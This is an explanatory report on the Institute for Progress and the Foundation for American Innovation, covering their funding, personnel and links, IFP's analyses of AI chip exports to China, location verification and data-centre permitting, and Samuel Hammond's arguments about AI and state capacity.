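# The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation in US AI policy

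## What are the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) are nonprofit think tanks in Washington, D.C. Both want the United States to invent and build faster, and both now devote much of their effort to artificial intelligence. They focus on the chips and electricity it needs and on the federal government's ability to keep up with it. IFP tries to work with both parties, while FAI is on the political right and takes money from technology companies and investors. IFP opened to the public in 2022, and FAI took its present name in 2023.

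A think tank pays researchers to work out what government should do and to persuade officials to do it. Besides publishing reports, the Institute for Progress (IFP) gives federal agencies technical help and holds briefings on Capitol Hill, according to its *Team* page. In a single quarter, according to a mid-2025 letter to supporters, staff at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) testified to a House subcommittee on government waste, filed comments with the Federal Communications Commission, placed op-eds in national newspapers and led coalition letters defending an Energy Department office that lends to nuclear and other energy projects. Researchers at both organizations are expected to promote their own work. On the policy podcast ChinaTalk in April 2026, IFP co-founder Caleb Watney and FAI executive vice president Max Bodach argued that whoever writes a brief should take it to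 Congress.

Think tanks supply government with staff as well as policy papers. FAI runs a part-time Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for about 20 early- and mid-career professionals at a time, and it reported in autumn 2025 that two members of the first class had taken AI jobs at the White House. Some of them might have got there without the fellowship, since it recruits people who already work in policy. People also move from government to think tanks. Dean Ball advised on AI in the White House science office before he became a senior fellow at FAI, according to his biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

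A few terms recur in the work of both organizations. *Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Export controls* are US rules that require a license to sell certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests advanced AI models. Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis put CAISI's budget at roughly $15 million a year and estimated that it needs at least $84 million to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to a summary of their work in the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* for May 2026.

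That shortfall is a problem of *state capacity*, which IFP's other co-founder, Alec Stapp, defined in a book review for American Affairs as "the ability of the government to accomplish its policy goals". It depends on staff, money, skills and workable procedures. A government may have all the legal powers it needs over AI but lack the engineers to use them.

### The Institute for Progress

Watney and Stapp founded IFP in 2021 and launched it on January 20, 2022. *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney, 2022) gave its mission as speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". Both founders had worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and then run policy programs at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats.

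That mixed background suits the way IFP works. In the ChinaTalk episode's phrase, IFP "pulls the rope sideways." Where the parties are in a tug-of-war, it looks for changes that neither side has yet opposed.

It works in five areas:

- metascience, meaning the study of how science is funded and organized, and how to get more breakthroughs out of it
- high-skilled immigration
- biotechnology, including protection against pandemics
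- infrastructure, chiefly the permits and procedures that slow construction
- emerging technology, which is where most of the AI work sits

Within these, IFP picks issues it considers important, tractable and neglected, meaning that success would make a big difference, there is an opening to make progress now, and few others are working on them. This test helps explain why the institute has a program on skilled immigration and none on healthcare reform. IFP also applies it within the immigration program, where it favors clarifying what the executive branch can already do with underused visa categories over campaigning for a comprehensive bill in Congress.

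The neglectedness test follows from IFP's stated goal of *counterfactual impact*, the difference an organization makes compared with what would have happened without it. An institute that adds its name to a popular bill may have no counterfactual impact, even if the bill passes. IFP says that it tries not to count published papers as success. This standard is demanding and hard for outsiders to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if IFP had stayed silent. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, one of IFP's early backers, has praised its record on this measure, but a funder's praise for its own grantee is weak evidence.

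IFP had a 35-person team in May 2026. Two months later it lost one of its two chief executives, Caleb Watney, to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), dated July 9, that he would oversee its work on US AI policy, its Abundance and Growth Fund and its government relations. He took over the US AI portfolio from Luke Muehlhauser, whose team keeps the international side. Watney had managed IFP's work on AI, metascience and immigration, so his departure affected the AI program more directly than Stapp's would have. In November 2026, the Institute for Progress' page on Caleb Watney still listed him as a board member.

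Alec Stapp stayed at the Institute for Progress, whose page on him listed his title as co-CEO in August 2026, a month after Watney's move, but didn't list another co-CEO. It is unclear whether Stapp now runs the institute alone or shares the post with someone new.

Tim Fist, director of emerging technology policy, leads the Institute for Progress' AI team. According to his page on the institute's website, he was previously head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, and a machine learning engineer, and then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. In mid-2026, the institute's *Emerging Technology* page listed Saif Khan, Tim Hwang, Tao Burga and Georgia Adamson among his colleagues. The team's best-known reports deal with chips and data centers, but IFP is also trying to build up the government's own expertise. In August 2026 it advertised for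 sourcing and programs staff in a program called "AI State Capacity", saying that the federal government needs people who understand AI deeply.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 under the names Lincoln Labs and Lincoln Network. George Mason University's National Security Institute described the network as a nonprofit that helps bridge the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington, and FAI has kept that purpose since its refounding in 2023. According to its *About* page, FAI aims to help policymakers become better stewards of innovation and to teach engineers and company founders how government works. Its subjects overlap heavily with IFP's and include technology and statecraft, frontier AI, government reform, energy and infrastructure, and science.

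IFP avoids taking a political side, while FAI, in ChinaTalk's summary, "builds a big tent on the right". FAI trains conservative policy staff and hosts Republican officials, and in 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* profiled it as a think tank shaping the "tech right". But it is not a reliable ally of Republican leaders. In 2025 FAI's Thomas Hochman and IFP's Pavan Venkatakrishnan warned House Republicans in a *Washington Post* op-ed that cuts to energy loans and tax credits could wreck President Trump's nuclear plans. Early in 2026 FAI's general counsel, Tim Hwang, and a colleague filed a brief supporting the AI company Anthropic in its suit against the Department of War (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). They argued that the government had to follow the process set by Congress before excluding the company from federal contracts on security grounds.

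Zach Graves leads FAI. He signed its mid-2025 letter to supporters as executive director and the next quarter's as president and CEO, and the Foundation for American Innovation's page on Zach Graves still listed him under the latter title in late 2026. He previously directed the technology program at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank where Watney was also once a fellow. Bodach is FAI's executive vice president, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's page on Max Bodach. FAI has not published a headcount to compare with IFP's 35. A 2025 version of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Our Team* page listed 23 team members and 17 non-resident fellows, and Graves has since reported considerable growth in staff and revenue.

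FAI started its AI program in April 2023. Samuel Hammond, for years FAI's chief economist, now directs the program. He renamed it Super Intelligence Policy in November 2026, and in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* he attributed the new name to the pace of recent progress. At the start of 2026, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich was director of AI policy and Hammond was senior economist.

Under its "open voice" policy, FAI lets its people endorse positions, talk to the press and contradict one another in public, so long as what they say fits its broad mission. Many advocacy groups instead expect staff to hold to one line. FAI as an institution generally takes no position, so a paper by Hammond is evidence of what Hammond thinks, and another fellow may think the opposite. The policy conveniently allows FAI to include both skeptics of AI regulation and people who worry about catastrophic risk,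 and to keep on good terms with donors who disagree about both. It also makes influence harder to attribute, because Graves's quarterly letters combine the successes of individual fellows into one list of policies on which FAI's scholars have "engaged".

US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. In March 2026, FAI launched FAI Action, a separate sister group under the part of the tax code that allows far more lobbying. FAI Action lobbies on energy and AI, while FAI keeps to research and education.

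### Who pays for them

IFP says its funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors and nonprofits. IFP refuses money from corporations and foreign governments. It reports that the vast majority of its funding is not tied to a particular project, which lets staff switch projects when an opening appears in Congress or an agency.

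The corporate rule applies only to gifts to IFP, so ventures that start with its help can raise money from any source. For example, Anthropic is among the supporters of Deliverome Bio, a medical research organization that came out of IFP's Launch Sequence. The Launch Sequence is a collection of projects to prepare for advanced AI.

FAI discloses at least some of its donors, and its list is far longer than IFP's. The foundations on it range from major conservative funders (Bradley, Sarah Scaife, Searle Freedom Trust) to Hewlett, Packard and Knight, which conservatives seldom consider their own. The list also includes Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk. FAI differs most from IFP in its corporate funding. Its corporate supporters and event sponsors have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the venture capital firm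 a16z, the chip designer Qualcomm, and power companies that stand to sell electricity to data centers. Nearly all of these companies have a financial interest in the policies FAI's fellows write about.

| | IFP | FAI |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate money | Refuses it | Accepts it, including from AI developers |
| Foreign-government money | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Donors it names | Four foundations, as examples | Dozens of foundations and companies |
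| Anonymous donors | Not stated | Yes, individuals |

FAI does not accept money from foreign governments or from entities with substantial ties to a country on the US list of foreign adversaries, such as China or Russia. Neither FAI's donor list nor IFP's funding page gives amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI paid FAI for a table at a gala or for a year of research. Some of FAI's individual donors are anonymous.

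Funders' records show that Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for FAI's policy work on AI safety in June 2023, two months after the AI program began. It later recommended another $423,500, which it labeled an "exit grant", the usual term for a last payment before a funder withdraws. The two grants total $976,000, a substantial sum for a new program, so a funder worried about the dangers of advanced AI helped start AI policy work at a think tank on the right. FAI's list of supporters includes past ones, so Coefficient Giving's place on it does not prove that it still funds FAI. The largest single grant in the records found for this report was for a project on the future of federal government, unrelated to AI safety. The Packard Foundation made that grant in 2025, for $1.7 million over two years.

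### How the two are connected

Graves, who heads FAI, is treasurer of IFP's board. Hwang is FAI's general counsel and a senior technology fellow at IFP. Venkatakrishnan was an infrastructure fellow at IFP when he wrote the *Post* op-ed with Hochman. By that autumn he was a policy advisor at FAI, and the two were co-hosting an FAI podcast.

Their largest joint product is the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook of 2025, a collection of proposals on industrial power, national security and frontier innovation. They published it with American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation. Hammond, Hwang and Hochman were among the contributors, and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, appeared at the launch on Capitol Hill. In June 2026 the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation organized an open letter asking Congress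 to require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders for bioweapons. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the institute's *IFP Update* for June 2026.

Coefficient Giving has also funded both organizations. Watney now oversees its US AI policy work and sits on IFP's board with Graves. The announcement of his appointment did not include a rule for grants to his former employer. IFP and FAI are separate organizations, and they have made opposite choices about corporate money and party politics. But when both endorse the same proposal, a congressional office should hesitate to count their agreement as two independent opinions.

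## What does the Institute for Progress propose on AI chips and data centers?

Since 2024, Tim Fist, a former machine learning engineer, and his colleagues on IFP's AI team have sought to keep the United States well ahead of China in compute and to have companies build the largest AI data centers on American soil, with strong protection against theft and sabotage.

IFP concedes that China matches or beats the United States in much of what AI requires. China trains more PhD graduates in science and engineering, has several times the electricity generation capacity, and has at least one AI company, DeepSeek, that has matched American rivals for efficiency. But it lacks advanced chips. A lead in chips tends to grow, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, because more compute leads to better products, which bring in money for more research.

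### Which chips to sell to China

AI companies use chips both to train models and to run them, which is called *inference*. Training speed usually depends on how many calculations a chip can do per second. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip's memory and its processor. US export controls set limits on processing performance, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made the H20 for China to stay under them. According to *The H20 Problem*, which the Institute for Progress published in April 2025, the H20 was slow at training but 20% faster at inference than the H100, which the government had banned from sale to China.

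That gap mattered more in 2025 than when officials wrote the rules, because developers had begun to use inference to build models as well as to serve customers. They had existing models generate training data and learn by trial and error. Newer models also gave better answers when they used more compute per question.

IFP urged BIS to stop shipments of about 1.3 million H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered for more than $16 billion. It argued that the orders were probably illegal already, because a separate rule bans exports of such chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer. To keep every cluster below the legal size limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over some 500 data centers, with fewer than about 2,700 in each. IFP based its argument mainly on the size of the orders and admitted that the buyers could in theory comply. Nvidia disclosed shortly afterward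 that the government had reached the same conclusion as IFP. IFP also asked BIS to consider limits on memory bandwidth, so that chips like the H20 would need a license in future.

By October 2025 officials were considering allowing Nvidia to sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest generation of chips, Blackwell. The B30A would reportedly have half the performance of the top chip, the B300, at about half the price. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that limiting the chip's performance would achieve little, because developers join thousands of chips into clusters and a Chinese company could buy twice as many. IFP estimated that, with the extra equipment needed to connect them, a B30A cluster would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster.

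IFP then estimated how sales to China would affect the US lead. It expected US companies to produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of 167,000. It assumed that US buyers would get three-quarters of the US chips not sold to China. If China bought none, US buyers would get about 5.17 million, or 31 times China's total. If smugglers took 4% of US output, a share that IFP derived from an estimate for 2024, China would gain another 276,000 and the lead would fall below 12 times. Legal sales equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output, about China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls, would cut the lead to four times.

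The results also depend on whether factories can make extra chips for China. If they can't, each chip sold there leaves one fewer for buyers elsewhere.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US lead if factories can make more | US lead if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31x | 31x |
| Smuggled chips only | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
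| Large sales by all US chip companies | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

In December 2025 IFP repeated the exercise for the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reported that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, and that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. For training, an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. IFP therefore assumed that the money China would have spent on Blackwells would buy only 70% as much compute if spent on H200s. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some continued smuggling of Blackwells.

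One further input made a large difference. Blackwell chips can calculate with numbers only four bits long, while Hoppers need at least eight. Shorter numbers make calculation faster but less exact, and a B300 runs three times as fast with four bits as with eight. Industry experts told IFP in 2025 that companies were not yet getting this extra speed in training, so IFP gave results for both cases:

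- With no exports and no smuggling, the US lead in 2026 would be 21 times if companies stayed with eight bits and 49 times if they moved to four.
- With unrestricted H200 exports, the lead would be between 4.0 and 1.3 times with eight bits, and between 6.7 and 2.1 times with four. The report's summary puts the lowest figure at 1.2.

*Foreign Affairs*, in a passage the Institute for Progress quoted in its January 2026 newsletter, summarized this as a lead of more than ten to one that could shrink to single digits or, in some scenarios, disappear. "Disappear" is slightly too strong for the H200, because the United States stays narrowly ahead even in IFP's worst case for that chip. China takes the lead only in the most extreme B30A scenario.

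All these ratios count only chips made in 2026, not those already in use. In October 2025 IFP estimated the existing US advantage in AI supercomputers at about fivefold. A ratio of 31 or 49 therefore describes how fast the gap would widen, and it overstates the gap itself. How many chips are sold matters more than which model. IFP expected China to buy more than 2 million chips in a year if sales were not limited, and the Carnegie Endowment argued that the real issue was whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

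The government allowed H200 sales to China under a January 2026 BIS rule, which IFP estimated could permit up to a million chips. Sellers must certify that exports won't reduce the supply to US customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) proposed a way to test such claims. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock would hurt Americans. Nvidia had reported 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and most US buyers had moved on to Blackwells. But Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip, compared with US online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, and some American customers might have wanted to buy at that price. IFP advised BIS to ask for private sales data.

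The case against making new H200s for China is much stronger. They compete with newer chips for factory capacity, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, all of which were scarce in 2026. Each H200 uses six stacks of memory, and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same type. If memory makers can't expand supply, making 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s, and US customers lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. These figures are upper limits, because any growth in memory output would reduce the US loss. But Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips in March 2026 to meet US demand, which suggests that the trade-off is real.

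### Do controls push China to make its own chips?

Critics of the controls think IFP is protecting the current US lead at the expense of a future one. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's progress toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Similarly, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the ban on better chips had given China exactly what it wanted.

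IFP replies that Chinese companies can't make enough chips to replace American ones. Using five outside estimates, it put the output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, at 1–4% of US production in 2025, and it expected 1–2% in 2026. According to IFP, Fist told *New York Times* readers that the 2026 figure was 2% of foreign output. Between 80% and 95% of the chips in one Huawei batch were reportedly defective, and China made almost no high-bandwidth memory in 2025. IFP therefore argues that American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's.

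The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* supports the estimate. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei, it puts the computing power of the company's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* equates 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese production, but this is weaker support because the production figure comes from IFP.

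IFP also doubts that sales would make China dependent on American technology. It expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, and Chinese regulators had already barred purchases of the H20. In *Back to the Future*, the research firm Rhodium Group found support for both sides. It concluded that the Biden-era controls had greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, but also that the plan to keep China dependent didn't fit Beijing's intentions.

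The weakness in IFP's reply is that low output in 2026 is little evidence that output will be low in 2030. IFP's forecast depends on keeping and tightening controls on chipmaking machines. IFP wants the United States and its allies to stop all sales of immersion lithography tools to China. These tools print the fine patterns on advanced chips, and China can't yet make them.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, looks further ahead. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so its ratios are lower than IFP's and can't be checked against them. In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets its companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. The US lead peaks at 7 times the Chinese total in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and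 3 times if it grows fast. In the other scenario, the government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses, which raises the 2027 lead from 6 to 12 times. By 2030 the lead is 17 times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast.

At any given pace of Chinese progress, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But critics argue that controls speed up that progress. If strict controls caused fast Chinese growth and looser ones prevented it, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and American companies would have given up Chinese revenue for a few years of greater advantage. Beijing is committed to making its own chips whatever the US does, which suggests that controls affect the pace less than this, though nobody has measured how much less.

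### Checking where chips are

Rhodium treats ending smuggling and unregulated remote access as a precondition for either policy. By IFP's figures, 276,000 smuggled chips would more than double China's supply. IFP's main remedy for smuggling is location verification, a form of chip security that would let BIS check which country a chip is in.

The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret key and return it. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The signature prevents a different chip from answering in its place, unless someone has extracted the key. Servers in several places can narrow the area, because the chip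 must be within range of all of them.

The test shows only the maximum distance between a chip and the server. A slow reply may come from a chip in another country or from a nearby one on a congested network, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. If the test places a chip within 1,000 km of a server in Singapore, the chip could be in either Malaysia or Indonesia. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data center will pass, because they are where their owner says they are. Remote access needs separate rules, such as those BIS issued in November 2026.

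Opponents object that such features create back doors, which hackers or the US government could use to spy on customers or disable their chips. But a location check doesn't require the server to read the customer's data or the chip to accept shutdown commands. The server records which chip replied and how long the reply took. IFP describes the method as privacy-preserving and says that it requires no new hardware. The design answers the objection well, but a badly written version could still contain a flaw that attackers exploit. The objection is stronger against remote shutdown, which is a separate feature.

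Nvidia and its competitors have little commercial reason to add location checks, since they profit indirectly when smugglers buy their chips. IFP proposes to change that incentive with stricter export controls on chips that lack the checks and are bound for countries where smuggling is common. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, also aims to strengthen enforcement.

### Building data centers at home

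Export controls don't determine where American companies build data centers, and by 2024 some were looking to the Gulf states, which offered cheap energy and money from sovereign wealth funds. IFP began its *Compute in America* series that June. The last part, which Fist and his colleague Arnab Datta published in February 2025, is a plan for building five-gigawatt clusters in the United States within five years. Five gigawatts is the output of several nuclear power plants and about 50 times what the largest AI clusters used at the time.

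The Institute for Progress identified electricity as the main obstacle to building AI data centers, even though it is a small part of their cost. Its paper *Special Compute Zones* puts the capital cost of an H100 data center at about $11,250 per chip per year and the cost of power at 5% of that. Owners want such expensive equipment to run day and night, so they need a power supply that doesn't stop when the wind drops.

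New electricity supply is slow to arrive. A transmission line takes ten years on average to build, and developers withdraw more than 70% of the energy projects waiting to join the grid. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the plan, Datta blamed the risk of lawsuits and cited the Cardinal Hickory line, which spent a decade in the approval process. Building on federal land reduces local control but subjects projects to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Equipment is also scarce, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

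IFP's solution is the special compute zone, an area where very large AI data centers get faster permits in return for meeting security standards. A White House "czar" would choose the sites, favoring federal land and retiring coal plants that already have grid connections. Fist's short version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, lists the legal tools:

- The Defense Production Act lets the president move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues.
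- The same act allows loans for new energy technology, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants, and has a clause that Fist would use to waive NEPA for high-priority facilities.
- Agencies can exempt steps that do no material harm, such as design work and site surveys, from environmental review.
- Emergency provisions in NEPA and a national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act can shorten or replace the usual process.

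In return, companies would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers. IFP argues that they won't do so on their own, because each fears falling behind its rivals if it spends time and money on security. Faster access to power would make up for that lost time and money. The government would help by screening staff, advising on threats and attacking the data centers' defenses to find weak points.

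The plan has drawbacks that IFP tends to play down. Moving one turbine order up the queue delays some other power plant, because it doesn't increase the supply of turbines. IFP also expects natural gas to supply much of the power in the near term, and it criticized President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure for requiring clean energy. General permitting reform, which IFP also supports, weakens the government's ability to impose security conditions, because a company that can get a fast permit without them has no reason to accept them.

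### Faster grid connections

In June 2026 IFP applied the same bargain to data centers that want to connect to the public grid. The utility Dominion had requests for about 70 gigawatts from large users, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever met. Ben Schifman's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) create a fast lane for data centers that meet binding security rules and can cut their power use when the grid is under strain. IFP had asked for much the same in its comments on FERC's earlier proposal.

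Schifman's proposed security rules are meant to protect the grid, while those in the special compute zones are mainly meant to stop the theft of AI models. Software can make thousands of AI chips stop or start together in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminum smelter changes its power use slowly. An attacker who took over a data center's controls could switch gigawatts on and off until the grid became unstable. Schifman would require companies to separate those controls from their other networks, restrict remote access and bring in outside inspectors.

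The body that sets reliability standards for the grid had issued only voluntary guidance on these risks, and Schifman expected no binding standards before 2028. His rules would fill only part of that gap, because they would apply to data centers that chose the fast lane but not to those that waited in the ordinary queue or generated their own power off the grid.

On June 18, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for data centers, according to the Department of Energy (2026). In *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks Large Load Show Cause Orders*, FERC commissioner Rosner (2026) called for connection studies suited to data centers and better data on how they affect the grid.

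## What does Samuel Hammond argue about AGI and state capacity?

Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's program on advanced AI, thinks AI could cause governments to fail even if it works as its makers intend. He is concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He expects AGI to give individuals and companies powers that public agencies can't match or supervise, unless those agencies change much faster than they usually do.

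Hammond is an economist. According to his page at the Foundation for American Innovation, he worked on regional development for the Canadian government, held a graduate fellowship at Mercatus and directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank where he remains a senior fellow. He was an anarchist as a teenager and has written that he "learned to love the state" after concluding that a world without governments would soon produce new ones. He still distrusts bureaucracy, but he thinks personal liberty depends on a strong state.

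### Why AI might weaken the state

Hammond made his case in 2023 in essays on his newsletter, Second Best, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished as *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The argument has four steps:

1. AI makes it much cheaper to find things out and to act on them.
2. The size and shape of governments depend on such costs, so a large change in costs calls for different institutions.
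3. Companies and individuals adopt AI faster than governments do.
4. A government that falls behind either loses its functions to private organizations or tries to regain control through mass surveillance.

To illustrate the fall in costs, Hammond imagines cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could give up on privacy, build thicker walls or let the state inspect everyone's glasses. AI can already detect bodies by how they disturb Wi-Fi signals and identify people by their walk.

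Information that is easy to gather isn't always reliable, though. Hammond cites a system that detects lies from a picture of a face with more than 93% accuracy. Suppose an airport used it on a million travelers, of whom 1,000 were lying, and it was right 93% of the time for both liars and honest people. It would catch 930 liars and accuse about 70,000 honest travelers. The evidence that AI makes it easier to act is stronger. In May 2026, IFP reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own.

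Hammond takes the link between costs and institutions from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies do work in-house when outside contractors are hard to find and monitor. The second part of *AI and Leviathan* applies this idea to governments. It cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso's study of the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, which found that the bureaucracy grew as railroads and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor. Hammond accepts the finding and leaves open whether AI will make bureaucracies grow or shrink, so his prediction of a weaker state rests mainly on who adopts AI first.

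He expects private organizations to win that race partly because the law restrains them less. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing a suspect to give evidence against himself. Federal law bars employers from forcing staff to take lie detector tests, but nobody could enforce that rule against a boss who secretly used AI to look for signs of lying in a recording of an employee's face. Events in 2026 support his view that government is slow. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

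The last step draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are roughly balanced. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of a "despotic Leviathan" on one side and an "absent Leviathan" on the other. Despotism could arise without a would-be dictator, because voters might demand controls everywhere if anyone could do great harm with AI. Hammond points out that a few terrorists in 2001 brought about a lasting increase in surveillance, which he considers an overreaction. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI*, written before the 2024 election, he therefore warned that spreading AI as widely as possible could hasten an all-seeing state.

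The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes the other failure, in a scenario where the US government barely changes. Regulators lose track of the economy in the early 2030s, courts send more and more disputes to private AI judges, and by 2040 much of American life has moved into privately run cities. Hammond expected AI that could pass for a person on most tasks to become possible by 2029. AI has kept up with that schedule, but the scenario's most important prediction, the breakdown of institutions, can't be tested for several years. He also predicted a worldwide rush to nationalize compute by 2027, but the largest American data centers are still privately owned.

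Hammond's historical evidence is little help with timing. He links the printing press to the English Civil War, which began about two centuries after the press appeared, and a theory that allows for so long a delay is hard to disprove.

### An agency flooded with requests

Hammond's *White House Policy on AI*, his December 2023 testimony to a House oversight subcommittee, gives a more concrete example. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies. Hammond expects AI agents to write these requests and appeal the refusals, until agencies receive far more than they can answer. He compares the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers disable a website by overwhelming it with traffic, except that every request would be legitimate.

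Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests a month and has just enough staff to answer them. If AI raises the number to 3,000, the office will be 24,000 requests behind after a year, or two years' work at its old pace. If software doubles the staff's output, the backlog will still grow by 1,000 a month. The office must triple its output to keep up, and it may have to do so again when requesters get better AI agents.

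Hammond proposes letting AI review and release records automatically, which could eventually make government more transparent. But an agency could also charge a small fee, check identities or limit the number of requests per person. These measures need little new technology and would restore some of the difficulty that AI removed from filing requests. They would also deter some of the journalists and citizens the law is meant to help. A government that fails to modernize may therefore survive by serving the public worse, which is less dramatic than either of Hammond's Leviathans and probably more likely.

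AI can help agencies as well as overwhelm them. About 30 lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission police competition in the US healthcare industry, and Hammond described them reading tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand. A language model could pick out the most suspicious emails for a lawyer to check. But legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would miss most violations. If AI caught nearly all of them, those laws would become much harsher, which is one reason Hammond wants broad deregulation alongside modernization.

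### Will slow institutions slow AI down?

Hammond's critics also think institutions change slowly but draw a different conclusion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI will transform society at a pace set more by human and organizational change than by what the technology can do. Two of them made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

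Hammond asked Congress whether the Food and Drug Administration, which approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, could cope with 500 or 5,000. Kapoor and his colleagues note that clinical trials take years, however much AI speeds up drug discovery. New drugs would therefore reach the agency more gradually than Hammond's numbers imply, giving it some time to prepare.

The records office would have no such protection. A hospital can't prescribe a new drug until other organizations have tested and approved it, but a person with an AI agent can file 1,000 requests without anyone's cooperation. The same is true of lawsuits, complicated tax returns and comments on proposed regulations. Kapoor and his colleagues are therefore more convincing about medicine, while Hammond is more convincing about the parts of government that must respond to whatever the public sends them.

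Kapoor and colleagues agree with Hammond that institutions need serious reform. They ask, for example, how to make drug testing faster, and they criticize people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. But they regard today's institutions as a source of stability, while Hammond doubts that the institutions created after an explosion in AI capabilities would have much in common with liberal democracy.

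### What he wants government to do

Hammond's early proposals were the most ambitious. In May 2023 he called for a government project, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) describes in detail. It would sort AI development into three levels of risk:

- Companies could continue ordinary work with existing models freely.
- To build models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private.
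- They could carry out the riskiest training only in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks.

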